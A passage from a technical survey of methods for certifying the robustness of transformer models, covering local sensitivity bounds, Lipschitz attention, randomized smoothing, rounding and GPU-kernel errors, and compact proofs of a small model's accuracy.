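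### Local sensitivity of ordinary attention

Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention*, used a local bound to produce certificates. Their method, LoFAST, bounds how far the output can move from its clean value when the input moves by at most ε. This is less demanding than a local Lipschitz constant, which must hold for every pair of points in the perturbation set.

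The method separates the change in the product of a weight a and a value v into two parts. With a′ and v′ for the perturbed quantities,

a′v′ − av = a(v′ − v) + (a′ − a)v′.

In a(v′ − v), the weight keeps its clean value, so this part is linear in the perturbation. Its largest size is ε times a spectral norm, which a computer can find exactly, even for all heads and the residual connection together. For (a′ − a)v′, LoFAST uses the fact that the change in the softmax weights is never larger in norm than the change in the scores. It bounds the change in the scores by a term proportional to ε plus a term proportional to ε², and multiplies this bound by a bound on the size of the perturbed values.

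The two-word example from the section on fixed planes shows how tight this is. The first word has q = 1 + t, k = 1 + t and v = 2 + t, with t between −0.2 and 0.2, and the second has a key of 0 and a value of −1. The clean output, at t = 0, is 1.19.

- With the weights fixed, the output moves by at most 0.73 × 0.2 = 0.15.
- The score changes by at most 0.4 + 0.04 = 0.44. The two values form a vector of length at most 2.44, so the change in the weights adds at most 1.07.

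The output therefore lies between −0.02 and 2.41. The fixed planes gave 0.61 to 2.79, and the true range is 0.83 to 1.59. LoFAST could be tighter, because Yudin and colleagues prove that softmax at least halves the length of any change in the scores, which would narrow the bounds to 0.51 and 1.88.

For a whole network, LoFAST passes the bound from layer to layer and certifies the prediction if the margin exceeds √2 times the final bound. Havens and colleagues compared it with α,β-CROWN on small vision transformers, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and ℓ2 distance. The table gives the share of images that each method certified and the average time per image:

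| Layers | α,β-CROWN, ε = 0.02 | LoFAST, ε = 0.02 | α,β-CROWN, ε = 0.05 | LoFAST, ε = 0.05 | Time, α,β-CROWN | Time, LoFAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41.2% | 29.1% | 14.1% | 16.0% | 6.7 s | 0.055 s |
| 4 | 42.9% | 28.9% | failed | 11.9% | 13.3 s | 0.077 s |
| 5 | 44.7% | 27.6% | failed | 8.3% | 20.4 s | 0.094 s |

The failures were numerical overflows, and with six layers α,β-CROWN ran out of memory. LoFAST was more than 100 times faster but certified fewer images at the smaller radius, and the share it certified at the larger radius halved between three and five layers. The methods also succeed on different images, so running LoFAST first and α,β-CROWN on the remaining images raised the certified share for a three-layer model at ε = 0.05 from 14.4% to 20.0%, in less time.

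These models use ordinary attention, but the rest of the network is unusual. They replace layer normalisation with a step that shortens long vectors and leaves short ones unchanged, their feed-forward layers have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and training kept the spectral norms of their value and output matrices below 1. Havens and colleagues found these limits crucial for useful certificates, so the results do not show that LoFAST could certify a transformer trained in the usual way.

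### ART: certified radii and accuracy under attack

A single constant gives the same bound in every direction. *ART* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) instead uses an Attention Sensitivity Tensor, which contains, for each pair of input and output coordinates, an upper bound on how fast the output can change with the input. For a 32-word sentence with 256-coordinate embeddings, a head with 64 output coordinates per word has about 17 million such bounds.

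ART computes the bounds with interval arithmetic, including the endpoint products for each query and key coordinate. It therefore depends on the loose product bounds that a global constant would avoid, but applies them to slopes. During training, ART adds the sum of the bounds to the loss, which encourages less sensitive attention.

On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, ART raised the accuracy of a BERT classifier under three word-substitution attacks from between 5% and 10% to 85.3%, 72.9% and 78.3%. Accuracy on unchanged reviews stayed almost the same, at 91.9%, and training took about as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy differed by up to about 12 percentage points between attacks, so accuracy under one attack is a poor predictor of accuracy under another.

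Bouri and colleagues also report certified radii, within which no attack would change the prediction. They compute each radius by dividing the margin by a sensitivity derived from the tensor. On IMDB, they report that 99.4% of predictions are certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 and 93.8% at a radius of 1. The first figure exceeds the model's accuracy because it counts all predictions that stay the same, correct or not.

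The published argument does not prove these radii. It limits only the change in the predicted class's score, not rises in the others. If the scores are 1 and 0, the label changes when the first falls by 0.6 and the second rises by 0.6, although neither moves by as much as the margin of 1. The proof also replaces a sum of absolute values with a sum in which positive and negative terms can cancel, which can make the sensitivity too small. It assumes that the input affects the scores only through one attention step, but BERT has 12 layers with residual connections around each step. Finally, the experiment approximates the sensitivity instead of bounding it.

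The same problem affects a plot that shows synonyms for "fantastic" within the reported radii. The plot projects the embeddings onto two dimensions, which can only shorten distances, so a word that appears inside a circle may be outside it in the full space. ART's results are good evidence of resistance to known attacks, but its radii are estimates.

### Changing the attention step

If the dot product causes the unlimited slope, a designer can replace it. **Distance-based attention**, which Kim and colleagues proposed, uses the score

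sᵢⱼ = −‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖² / √d.

A distant word now receives an exponentially small weight, so it has little effect on the output. In the three-word example, the slope becomes 1.42 for c = 1 and almost exactly 1 for c = 10 and c = 100. The constant is guaranteed to be finite only if the query and key matrices are the same. For n words and the ℓ2 norm, the published bound on the constant still grows roughly as √n log n.

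On a small next-character prediction task, attention based on distances performed about as well as attention based on dot products but needed more layers. With two layers, the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 1.061 for dot products, 1.168 for distances and 1.246 for distances with the layer scaled to keep its constant below 1. The best results at any depth were 1.017 for dot products with 8 layers, 1.008 for distances with 12 and 1.029 for scaled distances with 16.

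**Normalised queries and keys** limit the scores in another way. In its review of the field, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes LipsFormer, which computes each score as the cosine of the angle between query and key, multiplied by a scale factor. LipsFormer also replaces layer normalisation, whose slope grows without limit as the standard deviation of its input approaches zero. Dividing a query by its length causes the same problem when the length is near zero, unless the program adds a small constant to the length.

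Recent tests found larger losses than the character task did. Bouri and colleagues compared the designs on a small vision transformer. "Under attack" means accuracy under a multi-step gradient attack with pixel changes of up to 8/255:

| Attention | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 87.1% | 63.5% | 22.4% |
| Distance | 79.7% | 53.2% | 13.4% |
| Cosine (LipsFormer) | 71.1% | 40.1% | 4.2% |

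The redesigned models were less accurate and easier to attack. This is possible because robustness depends on the ratio of margin to sensitivity. Dividing every class score by 1,000 divides both the Lipschitz constant and the margin by 1,000, so the radius does not change.

**Enforced weight norms** keep the dot product but limit the weight matrices around it. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) cap the spectral norm of every weight matrix after each training step. They also divide the attention scores by d instead of √d and remove layer normalisation. An ordinary residual connection adds a block's output to its input, so even a block with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can double the overall constant, and 12 such blocks can multiply it by 4,096. To avoid this, they take a weighted average of the input and output instead.

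With two million parameters and text by Shakespeare, a model with a constant below 2 reached 60% accuracy. At 145 million parameters, on text from the internet, the cost was severe:

| Model | Bound on the Lipschitz constant | Accuracy on the next token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 39.4% |
| Norms capped at 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Norms capped at 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

A margin of 10 divided by 10²⁶⁴ gives a radius of about 10⁻²⁶³, which is useless as a certificate. The true constant is probably far smaller than the bound. On a test batch, the largest activation in the capped model was 160, versus 148,480 in the ordinary one. But the bound multiplies the worst case of every layer, so it doesn't show how robust the model is. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that progress may require a different architecture or something better than a global bound.

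Another option is to remove attention. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes image classifiers with more than a billion parameters and deterministic certificates. These classifiers mix information between positions by shifting it in a fixed pattern and multiplying by matrices that preserve length. Neither the shifts nor the matrices depend on the input, so no step multiplies two quantities that vary with it. LipNeXt outperformed earlier certified models on four image datasets, including ImageNet. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models, and they consider Lipschitz attention better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

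### Training against the verifier's bounds

Certified training keeps the architecture and changes the weights so that a verifier can prove more. Each training step computes a lower bound on every margin over the perturbation set and adjusts the weights to raise these bounds.

Interval bounds failed on the toy network because they put the margin's lower bound at 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5. If training halves the weight on h, the bound becomes 1 − 1.5 + 1.5 = 1 and the proof succeeds. The true minimum rises less, from 1.5 to 2, so much of the bound's improvement comes from the network being easier to analyse.

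According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), state-of-the-art methods rely on interval bounds, even though these are the loosest available. One variant, CROWN-IBP, uses intervals for the inner layers and linear bounds for the final output, then moves gradually to intervals alone. Another, MTL-IBP, combines the interval loss with the loss on inputs found by an attack (*CTBENCH*, 2024). This allows a trade-off between provable robustness and ordinary accuracy.

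Published examples for transformers are few and small. Kaulen and colleagues report that the three-layer vision transformer in the verification competition was trained mainly on attacked images, with an interval loss added at a weight of 0.01. The competition's only other vision transformer had two layers and was trained without an interval loss. The models also differ in patch size and training radius, so the competition results cannot show how much the interval loss helped.

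Attention makes certified training difficult because interval bounds on it loosen quickly with depth, so at any useful radius a deep model begins training with a very negative bound. The easiest way to raise the bound may be to shrink the weights until attention hardly responds to the input, which would also reduce accuracy. Havens and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they limited the value and output matrices directly. The strictest limit, a spectral norm of 0.25, reduced sensitivity but lowered clean accuracy too much.

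### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no information about what happens inside the model. It builds a new classifier from an existing one by running the model on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and choosing the class the model predicts most often.

The certificate depends on how much the noisy inputs overlap when the original input moves. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and the model gives the winning class with probability p. Among all classifiers with this p, the easiest to attack is one whose boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's movement. Moving the input by a distance r towards that boundary reduces the probability to

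Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The winning class keeps more than half the votes as long as

r < σ Φ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5, a probability of 0.9 gives an ℓ2 radius of 0.64, and 0.99 gives 1.16. The argument treats the model as a black box, so attention products, softmax and depth do not affect the proof.

The true p is unknown, so the method estimates a lower bound from a sample of votes. This bound can be wrong with a small probability, which the user chooses. Even a unanimous vote leaves some uncertainty. With σ = 0.5 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of error, the largest possible radius depends on the number of model runs:

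| Model runs, all giving the same class | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Using a thousand times as many runs increases the radius by a factor of only about 2.5. More noise also increases the radius for a given p, but it makes the inputs harder to classify, so p usually falls.

Havens and colleagues credit Carlini and colleagues (2023) with using smoothing to certify image models with ordinary dot-product attention, and say its main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. LoFAST takes less than a tenth of a second per image on small models and its certificates have no sampling error, but its certified radii are much smaller.

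Text needs a different kind of noise, because adding a small random number to a word does not produce another word. Smoothing methods for text replace words with random synonyms, hide some words or add noise to word embeddings. Bouri and colleagues point out that these methods often assume that the defender knows which synonyms an attacker will use. In their comparison on IMDB, Text-CRS, a smoothing method from 2024, classified 91.5% of unchanged reviews correctly and 84.4% under a word-substitution attack. Two older smoothing methods, SAFER and RanMASK, had slightly higher accuracy on unchanged reviews but fell to 39.5% and 22.0% under the same attack. These figures show how much the choice of noise matters, but they measure accuracy under one attack, not the share of reviews certified as robust.

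A smoothing certificate applies only to the vote over the model's predictions on randomly perturbed copies of the input. The original transformer's prediction may still change within the certified radius, so a system that relies on the guarantee has to run the model many times for each input.

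## What stops the bounds from reaching large models

Randomized smoothing works on models of any size because it uses only the model's outputs. A method that bounds the model itself has to bound every step of the computation, including steps that most of the experiments described so far left out.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Layer normalisation keeps vectors at a steady size between sub-layers. It subtracts the mean μ of a vector's coordinates from each one and divides by their standard deviation:

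xᵢ → (xᵢ − μ) / √ν,

where ν is the average of (xᵢ − μ)² over the coordinates. A learned scale and shift usually follow.

In layer normalization, subtracting the mean is an affine step, so it adds no error. Dividing by the standard deviation does add error, because the standard deviation depends on every coordinate of the input. A verifier that breaks the division into simple operations has to bound the squares, a square root and a reciprocal, and then multiply each centred coordinate by that reciprocal, which is another product of two varying quantities.

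Suppose a vector has two coordinates, a and b, and a − b lies between 1 and 3. The centred first coordinate and the standard deviation both equal (a − b)/2, which lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Layer normalization divides the first by the second, so the output is always 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two as unrelated and returns a range of 1/3 to 3. If looser bounds let the standard deviation fall to 0.01, the upper end rises to 150. With more coordinates the outputs do vary, but their squares always average 1. Bounding each operation separately loses this constraint, just as it loses the constraint that attention weights sum to one.

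Shi and colleagues found that their models reached comparable accuracy without the division in layer normalisation, and other groups also removed, softened or replaced it. The resulting proofs apply only to models trained with these changes, so they do not carry over to existing language models. Meta's LLaMA language models use root-mean-square normalisation, which does not subtract the mean but still divides by a quantity that varies with the input.

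Normalisation also helps verification. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models*, show that normalising vectors just before attention, as GPT-3 and LLaMA do, limits how sensitive attention can be, whatever the size of the input. Before the learned scale is applied, a normalised vector with 256 coordinates has a length of 16, so no coordinate can exceed 16, however loose the earlier bounds were. Without normalisation, the slope of dot-product attention is unlimited because keys can be arbitrarily large. Removing the division from normalisation makes the normalisation step easier to bound but also removes this limit.

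### Gated feed-forward layers

The feed-forward network described in the first section multiplies by fixed matrices and applies a ReLU in between. LLaMA and many other recent language models instead use a gated version called SwiGLU. It multiplies the incoming vector by two different matrices, applies the function SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) to one of the results, multiplies the two results together coordinate by coordinate, and then applies a third matrix. Both factors in the coordinate-by-coordinate product depend on the input.

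Suppose both matrices are the number 1 and the input x lies between −1 and 1. The gated product is x²/(1 + e^(−x)), which is never negative. SiLU(x) ranges from −0.27 to 0.73, so interval arithmetic puts the product between −0.73 and 0.73. The error has the same cause as it does for a query and a key computed from the same word, and McCormick's planes apply here unchanged.

Attention still involves more products than gating does. For a 32-token input, one layer of the smallest LLaMA model, which has about seven billion parameters, performs about 2.2 million query-key multiplications and about 350,000 gate multiplications. But gating also removes the ReLUs, and splitting ReLUs produced most of the gain from branch and bound on vision transformers.

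### How errors grow with depth

The output range of one layer becomes the rectangle on which the next layer bounds its products. Consider a layer with a query q = x and a key k = x − 1, where a residual connection adds x to their product. The output is

x + x(x − 1) = x².

If x lies between −w and w, with w below 1, the true output is smaller than the input, and stacking more such layers shrinks it further. Interval arithmetic puts the product between −w(1 + w) and w(1 + w), and adding x gives a half-width of 2w + w². Repeating this over L layers gives

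(1 + w)^(2ᴸ) − 1.

For w = 0.001, the computed half-widths are:

| Layers | Half-width from interval bounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.066 |
| 9 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 59 |
| 15 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |

Up to about nine layers, the half-width roughly doubles with each layer. After that the squared term takes over.

Linear bounds do far better on this example because they keep the cancellation between x and −x. With the planes halfway between each McCormick pair, the half-width after one layer is w², or one millionth. Real layers also amplify some changes, so a rough model of linear bounds needs two terms:

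w′ = gw + cw².

Here g is the factor by which a layer amplifies a change, and cw² is the gap left by the planes. While the width w is much smaller than g/c, the gap hardly matters and w grows by a factor of about g per layer. Once w exceeds g/c, the gap dominates and the bounds soon become useless. A proof therefore requires w to stay below g/c until the last layer, so the starting radius must shrink by a factor of about g for every layer added.

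The radii that fixed planes certified on SST fit this pattern. They fell by a factor of about 1.6 per layer between 3 and 12 layers. At that rate, a 32-layer model, like the smallest LLaMA, would have a certified radius of about 4 × 10⁻⁷. That figure is an extrapolation from small models with the division removed, and a large model could have a different g.

Perturbing more words also shrinks the certified radius. When Shi and colleagues let two words vary instead of one, the average ℓ2 radius on the three-layer Yelp model fell from 0.072 to 0.035, even though the two-word test used shorter sentences.

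### Memory and time

When only one word may vary, a forward pass of linear bounds stores a square block of coefficients for each position. Doubling the vector width quadruples the number of coefficients. Doubling the input length doubles it, or quadruples it if every word may vary.

The smallest LLaMA model has 4,096 coordinates per position and accepts up to 2,048 tokens. With one varying token, the coefficients for the vectors at a single layer would take about 275 GB in 32-bit numbers, compared with about 13 GB for the whole model in 16-bit numbers. If every token could vary, they would take about 560,000 GB. The computation also grows, because each block of coefficients has 4,096 columns, and passing them all through the weights takes about as much work as running the model on thousands of inputs.

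Backward passes also become more demanding as models get deeper. Shi and colleagues calculate that the number of coefficient blocks grows with the square of the number of sub-layers. They had to cut the vectors from 256 coordinates to 64 to test a fully backward pass. On the same small models, a purely forward pass took about half as long as their combined method, but it reduced the average ℓ2 radius on Yelp from 0.946 to 0.599.

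Better software has shortened verification. In *Faith*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2022) found that verifying a transformer took seconds while running it took milliseconds, and that dot products in which both factors vary accounted for about 45% of the verification time. Existing programs wasted part of their time handling the signs of the weights. Negative weights swap the lower and upper bounds, so these programs split each matrix into positive and negative parts, each about half zeros, and then read the same data from memory several times. Faith merges these operations so that the GPU reads the data once, which made verification 2.1 to 3.4 times as fast. If time grows with the square of depth, the average speedup of 2.6 allows about 1.6 times as many layers in the same time.

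Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) obtained larger gains with Scepter, a tool described in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*. A verifier spends much of its time working out which coefficients can be non-zero and how to store them. Both depend only on the network's architecture, so Scepter works them out once and generates a program reusable for other weights and inputs. For DeepPoly, a form of linear bound propagation, Scepter was 5.7 times as fast as auto_LiRPA. It also completed DeepPoly on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons, while the largest network any competing DeepPoly program completed had about 968,000.

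VGG-16 is a convolutional network, in which each neuron depends on a small window of the previous layer, so most coefficients are zero in a predictable pattern. Attention connects every position to every other, which leaves fewer zeros to exploit, so Scepter's gains may be smaller there. Scepter also computes the same bounds as the slower program, so its speed doesn't tighten a bound that is too loose to prove the property. The speed helps most when the verifier also splits the problem. With input splitting and a limit of 25 seconds per case, Scepter proved 68 properties on which auto_LiRPA ran out of time.

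### Verified models and models in use

Shi and colleagues ruled out BERT in 2020 as too hard to verify tightly with the methods of the time. The largest transformers in the experiments described so far are still small:

| Method or model | Layers | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Exact encoding | 1 | two heads of 4 coordinates, sparsemax |
| Exact softmax bound | 1 | small image classifiers |
| Branch and bound | 3 | about 70,000 parameters |
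| Local sensitivity bounds | 5 | restricted weights, modified normalisation |
| Tuned planes | 6 | one varying word |
| Fixed planes | 12 | 256 coordinates, one varying word |
| Zonotopes | 12 | one varying word |
| Polynomial zonotopes | 1 | first layer of GPT-2, attention patterns only |
| *In use:* GPT-2, smallest version | 12 | 768 coordinates, 124 million parameters |
| *In use:* Llama 3.1, largest version | 126 | 16,384 coordinates, 405 billion parameters |

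Comparing depth alone understates the difference in size. Twelve layers with the dimensions that Shi and colleagues used contain about six million weights, so the largest Llama 3.1 model is more than 60,000 times as big.

### Rounding

Nearly all these proofs describe a network that computes with exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million leaves it unchanged. As a result, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) names precision and the order of operations as the two most significant issues with floating-point arithmetic. GPUs add long sums in parallel, and the order can change with the hardware or the number of inputs processed together.

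The same numbers can make a proof false. Suppose x lies between 1 and 3 and a network computes the margin

m = (x + 10⁸) − 10⁸ − 0.5.

In real arithmetic the margin is x − 0.5, which is at least 0.5, so a verifier certifies the label. But the 32-bit program returns −0.5 for every x in the set.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit floating-point errors systematically. They searched efficiently for inputs to an already trained network that disproved a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks whose architecture and weights made an incomplete verifier give a wrong result. The second attack matters when the person who supplies a model benefits from its certificate.

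In a transformer, the attention scores are especially sensitive to rounding. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which a score near 50 can be off by 0.125 after rounding. Softmax takes the exponential of the score, so the weight's numerator changes by about 13%. Budzinskiy and colleagues derived a worst-case bound on the rounding error of a decoder (the kind of transformer behind most language models) with a single attention head per layer. For L identical layers, the bound grows as

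(1 + 4√d · S · κ)ᴸ.

S is the spectral norm of the product of the query and key matrices with every entry replaced by its absolute value, and κ is the largest singular value of their ordinary product divided by the smallest. Large or uneven query-key products therefore raise the bound at every layer. Budzinskiy and colleagues recommend computing the scores and softmax in higher precision.

The bound is far too loose to add to a certificate. Even if both matrices are the identity, so that S = κ = 1, the bound for a model with 256 coordinates grows by a factor of 65 per layer, or about 6 × 10²¹ over 12 layers. Budzinskiy and colleagues say their per-layer factor is a generous overestimate. In simulations with random weights and up to 40 layers, the average error grew almost exponentially, but the median was orders of magnitude lower because a few cases with very large errors dominated the average.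 A proof has to cover those cases too. The error also rose with the size of the query-key product, though more slowly than the bound suggests.

A verifier can instead widen each range by the rounding error of the operation that produced it, then propagate the extra width through the usual bounds. For a sum of 4,096 terms in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about 0.02% of the sum of the terms' absolute values, regardless of the order in which they are added. The extra width is therefore small for a small model in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. A vector of 256 coordinates, each about 1 in size, could then move by 0.06, about 15 times the radius that fixed planes certified at 12 layers. This can happen at every position and after every operation.

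The extrapolated radius of 4 × 10⁻⁷ for 32 layers would be of little use in bfloat16 anyway. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near 0.1 are about 0.0005 apart, so a coordinate near 0.1 could not change within the radius.

### Errors in the verifier's own rules

A proof also depends on the rules the verifier applies. People usually check these by hand, and mistakes get through. For example, GaLileo's published planes for softmax fail on some score boxes, and ART's radii do not follow from its argument. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a tool that automates the check. A verifier's developer writes its rules in a small language, and a solver looks for numbers that break them.

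To check the McCormick rule xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y, for example, the solver searches for values with x ≥ l_x and y ≥ l_y that make the inequality false, and finds none. If a typo turns the last minus sign into a plus, the solver reports a counterexample in which all four numbers are 1 and the inequality becomes 1 ≥ 3.

A rule is hard to check because it must hold in every possible network, and a verifier such as CROWN writes bounds in terms of neurons anywhere in the network. ProveSound replaces the network with a small symbolic one that stands for every part of a network to which the rule could apply. One successful check then covers networks of any depth, but it verifies only the mathematics of the rule. A mistake in the program that implements the rule could still produce a false certificate.

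Another approach is to check each certificate instead of the verifier. *TorchLean* (2026) defines neural networks inside Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from Lean's rules. It can check certificates from linear bound propagation against that definition, in exact or finite-precision arithmetic. Using the same definition to run and verify the model also guards against differences between the model that runs and the one that is verified. For instance, a proof may not apply to the running model if it uses the wrong attention mask, which tells the model which positions to ignore.

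### Errors in the attention kernels

TorchLean still relies on unverified GPU programs, called kernels, for speed. The most widely used attention kernels belong to the FlashAttention family, which processes the scores in blocks and never stores the full table of attention weights. As each new score s arrives, the kernel updates the largest score so far, m, and the running denominator, D:

m′ = max(m, s) and D′ = D · exp(m − m′) + exp(s − m′).

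In real arithmetic, FlashAttention gives exactly the same result as standard softmax attention. LeanDojo's *TorchLean API* contains a proof that its mathematical description of FlashAttention matches standard attention, but the GPU code is only tested against that description.

Tests can miss serious errors. *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean* (Sutter, 2026) describes TensorLean, a verifier for PTX, the low-level code that Nvidia's compiler produces from a kernel. For each kernel, TensorLean tries to prove that parallel threads never interfere with each other, that the kernel finishes, that its output is correct within a stated tolerance, and that it leaves all other memory unchanged.

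The team checked 149 kernel instances, including every kernel in FlashAttention-2, -3 and -4. TensorLean proved 83 correct, and the other 66 led the team to 38 bugs. FlashAttention accounted for 23 of the bugs, and 46 of its 102 instances failed at least one proof because of an error in the source code. Half of the bugs involved incorrect memory access, and 13 were numerical. FlashAttention-4 had a data race, in which the result depends on which thread reaches the memory first, that had never appeared in 17,760 test runs. A robustness certificate for the mathematical model does not rule out wrong answers caused by a bug like this.

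Two other projects from late 2026 prove GPU kernels correct. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026) models PTX in Lean and covers patterns common in modern kernels, such as pipelines of several kernels and programs that divide up the work as they run. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) verifies kernels written by language models. Its proofs use floating-point arithmetic because a proof over the reals can hide differences that affect behaviour. Its 30 test problems include activation functions and matrix multiplications. Both projects used language models to help produce the code or the proofs, which could make this kind of checking much less work. A proof about PTX does not cover the step in which Nvidia's software translates PTX into the machine code that the GPU runs.

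Kernel proofs could also help with robustness proofs. If a kernel's output is provably within t of exact attention, a verifier can widen the range of each attention output by t in both directions, and its certificate then covers the kernel's rounding. The extra width passes through all the later layers, so a deep model would need a very small t.

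## Proving behaviour beyond small perturbations

Even a certificate that covered rounding and the GPU program would apply only to one input and a small ball around it. The balls Zhang and colleagues use in embedding space are too small to contain any other word, so they represent changes made by an attacker who edits embeddings directly, not by a user who types different words.

Covering every prompt with such balls is not practical. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. A proof about all of them has to handle many prompts at once.

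A verifier can instead build a set from real sentences. Zhang and colleagues took five paraphrases of equal length and enclosed them and all the points between them in one zonotope, with a noise symbol for each paraphrase. The set was up to 3,500 times as wide as their usual ball. Inside the ball, both heads in the first layer of BERT-tiny, a two-layer version of BERT, passed every test. Over the paraphrases, one head provably kept its most-attended position in 43–57% of cases and the other in 0–57%, depending on the sentences. These results cover only attention in the first layer, not the model's answer.

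### Which properties can be stated

A program can check the condition "for every prompt of up to 100 tokens, the reply never contains this password", although a reply that spells the password backwards would satisfy it. Nobody has a comparable definition of a harmful or dishonest reply. A developer could train a second network to recognise harmful text and try to prove that the model never produces text that this network flags, but the second network's mistakes would carry over into the proof.

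Rules for agents, which are language models that act through software tools, can be more precise. "Never transfer money without approval" refers to actions that a program can observe. But *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that specification is still a bottleneck. Automatic translation of rules from English into a formal language usually produces valid syntax but often gets the meaning wrong, and a proof based on a wrong translation gives false assurance. The most mature alternative is runtime monitoring, which checks actions as the agent takes them and looks only one or a few steps ahead. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safe result.

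Long replies add another difficulty. Zhang and colleagues used 50 prompts to test whether GPT-2's next token stays the same anywhere in a ball around the input. Their method certified 98% of cases at a radius of 0.0005, 92% at 0.001 and 40% at 0.002. An attack failed to change the token in 100%, 96% and 90% of cases at the same radii.

If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, a verifier can chain such certificates. Once it has shown that the first token is the same for every input in the set, it appends that token and repeats the test. Every step must succeed, so if each step succeeded independently 92% of the time, only 19% of 20-token replies would be certified. Many systems choose tokens at random, so a verifier would also have to bound the probabilities of many possible continuations.

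The GPT-2 certificates, like the method's other results beyond the first layer, rely on sampled estimates, so they are not proofs. An earlier draft multiplied one of these estimates by 1.5, and an attack broke two of the certified cases. Multiplying by 2 instead removed both errors. However, the factor of 2 was chosen using the same kind of test that later found no errors, so passing that test is weaker evidence than passing it on fresh cases would be.

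### A proof about every input

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved statements about all possible inputs by choosing a very small task. Their transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. It has one layer with one attention head, 32 coordinates per vector, and neither a feed-forward network nor normalisation. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Each theorem has the form

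accuracy over all inputs ≥ b,

where a program computes b from the model's weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 models from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%, and devised 102 proof strategies. They also tested the approach on 604 models that read other numbers of inputs.

The attention products are much easier to handle here than in the earlier proofs. The query and the key each come from one of 64 tokens, so apart from a small effect of position, every score comes from a 64-by-64 table, and the proof needs no planar bounds. This works only in the first layer, before attention has mixed the tokens.

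The simplest proof uses brute force, running the model on every input and counting the correct answers. This gives an exact result but takes about 140 trillion operations, and each additional number in the input multiplies the number of cases by 64.

**Fewer cases.** A shorter proof uses the structure of attention. Take the input 10, 20, 40, 30. The model reads its answer from the last position, so 30 supplies the query. Consider a wrong answer, such as 35, and subtract the score of the right answer, 40, from its score. Multiplying this difference by the softmax denominator, which is always positive, gives a sum with one term per position:

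f(10) + f(20) + f(40) + f(30).

With the query fixed and position ignored, each term in the sum depends on only one token. The model ranks 40 above 35 when the sum is negative. The original input's sum is the average of the sums for two simpler inputs, [10, 10, 40, 30] and [20, 20, 40, 30], so if both of those are negative, the original must be too.

The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It allows for position by assuming the worst order. This takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and proves an average accuracy of 95.3%. The proved figure is lower than the model's actual accuracy because an input that the model gets right remains unproved if the model fails on one of that input's simpler versions.

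**A simple part and a remainder.** Still shorter proofs use an explanation of how the model works. Finding such explanations in a network's weights is called mechanistic interpretability. Gross and colleagues found that the rows of the score table are almost identical. Whatever the query, the score rises by about 1.24 when the key's number rises by one, so the head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to 41 as to 40. It then copies the number it attends to. In symbols, the table is

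S = σuvᵀ + R.

Here u is a nearly constant vector, the entries of v rise with the number, and σ is about 7,800. The largest singular value of the remainder R is only about 13. The proof computes the part built from u, v and σ exactly and assumes the worst case for R.

Although 13 is much smaller than 7,800, it is still too large for a proof that has to distinguish neighbouring numbers. Two entries in the same row of R can differ by up to √2 × 13, which is about 3.25 after attention divides the scores by √32. The scores for neighbouring numbers differ by only 1.24, so this bound doesn't rule out the head attending more to 40 than to 41 or even 42.

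| Proof | Average accuracy proved | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| At most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Shorter proof with the full score table | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Simple part, finer bound on the remainder | 67.5% | 4 million |
| Simple part, remainder bounded by singular values | 28.4% | 4 million |

The finer bound is based directly on how much entries within a row can differ. At this size, splitting the table saves no work, partly because the proof still requires multiplying out the matrices that turn attended tokens into outputs. Gross and colleagues found no good shortcut for that step.

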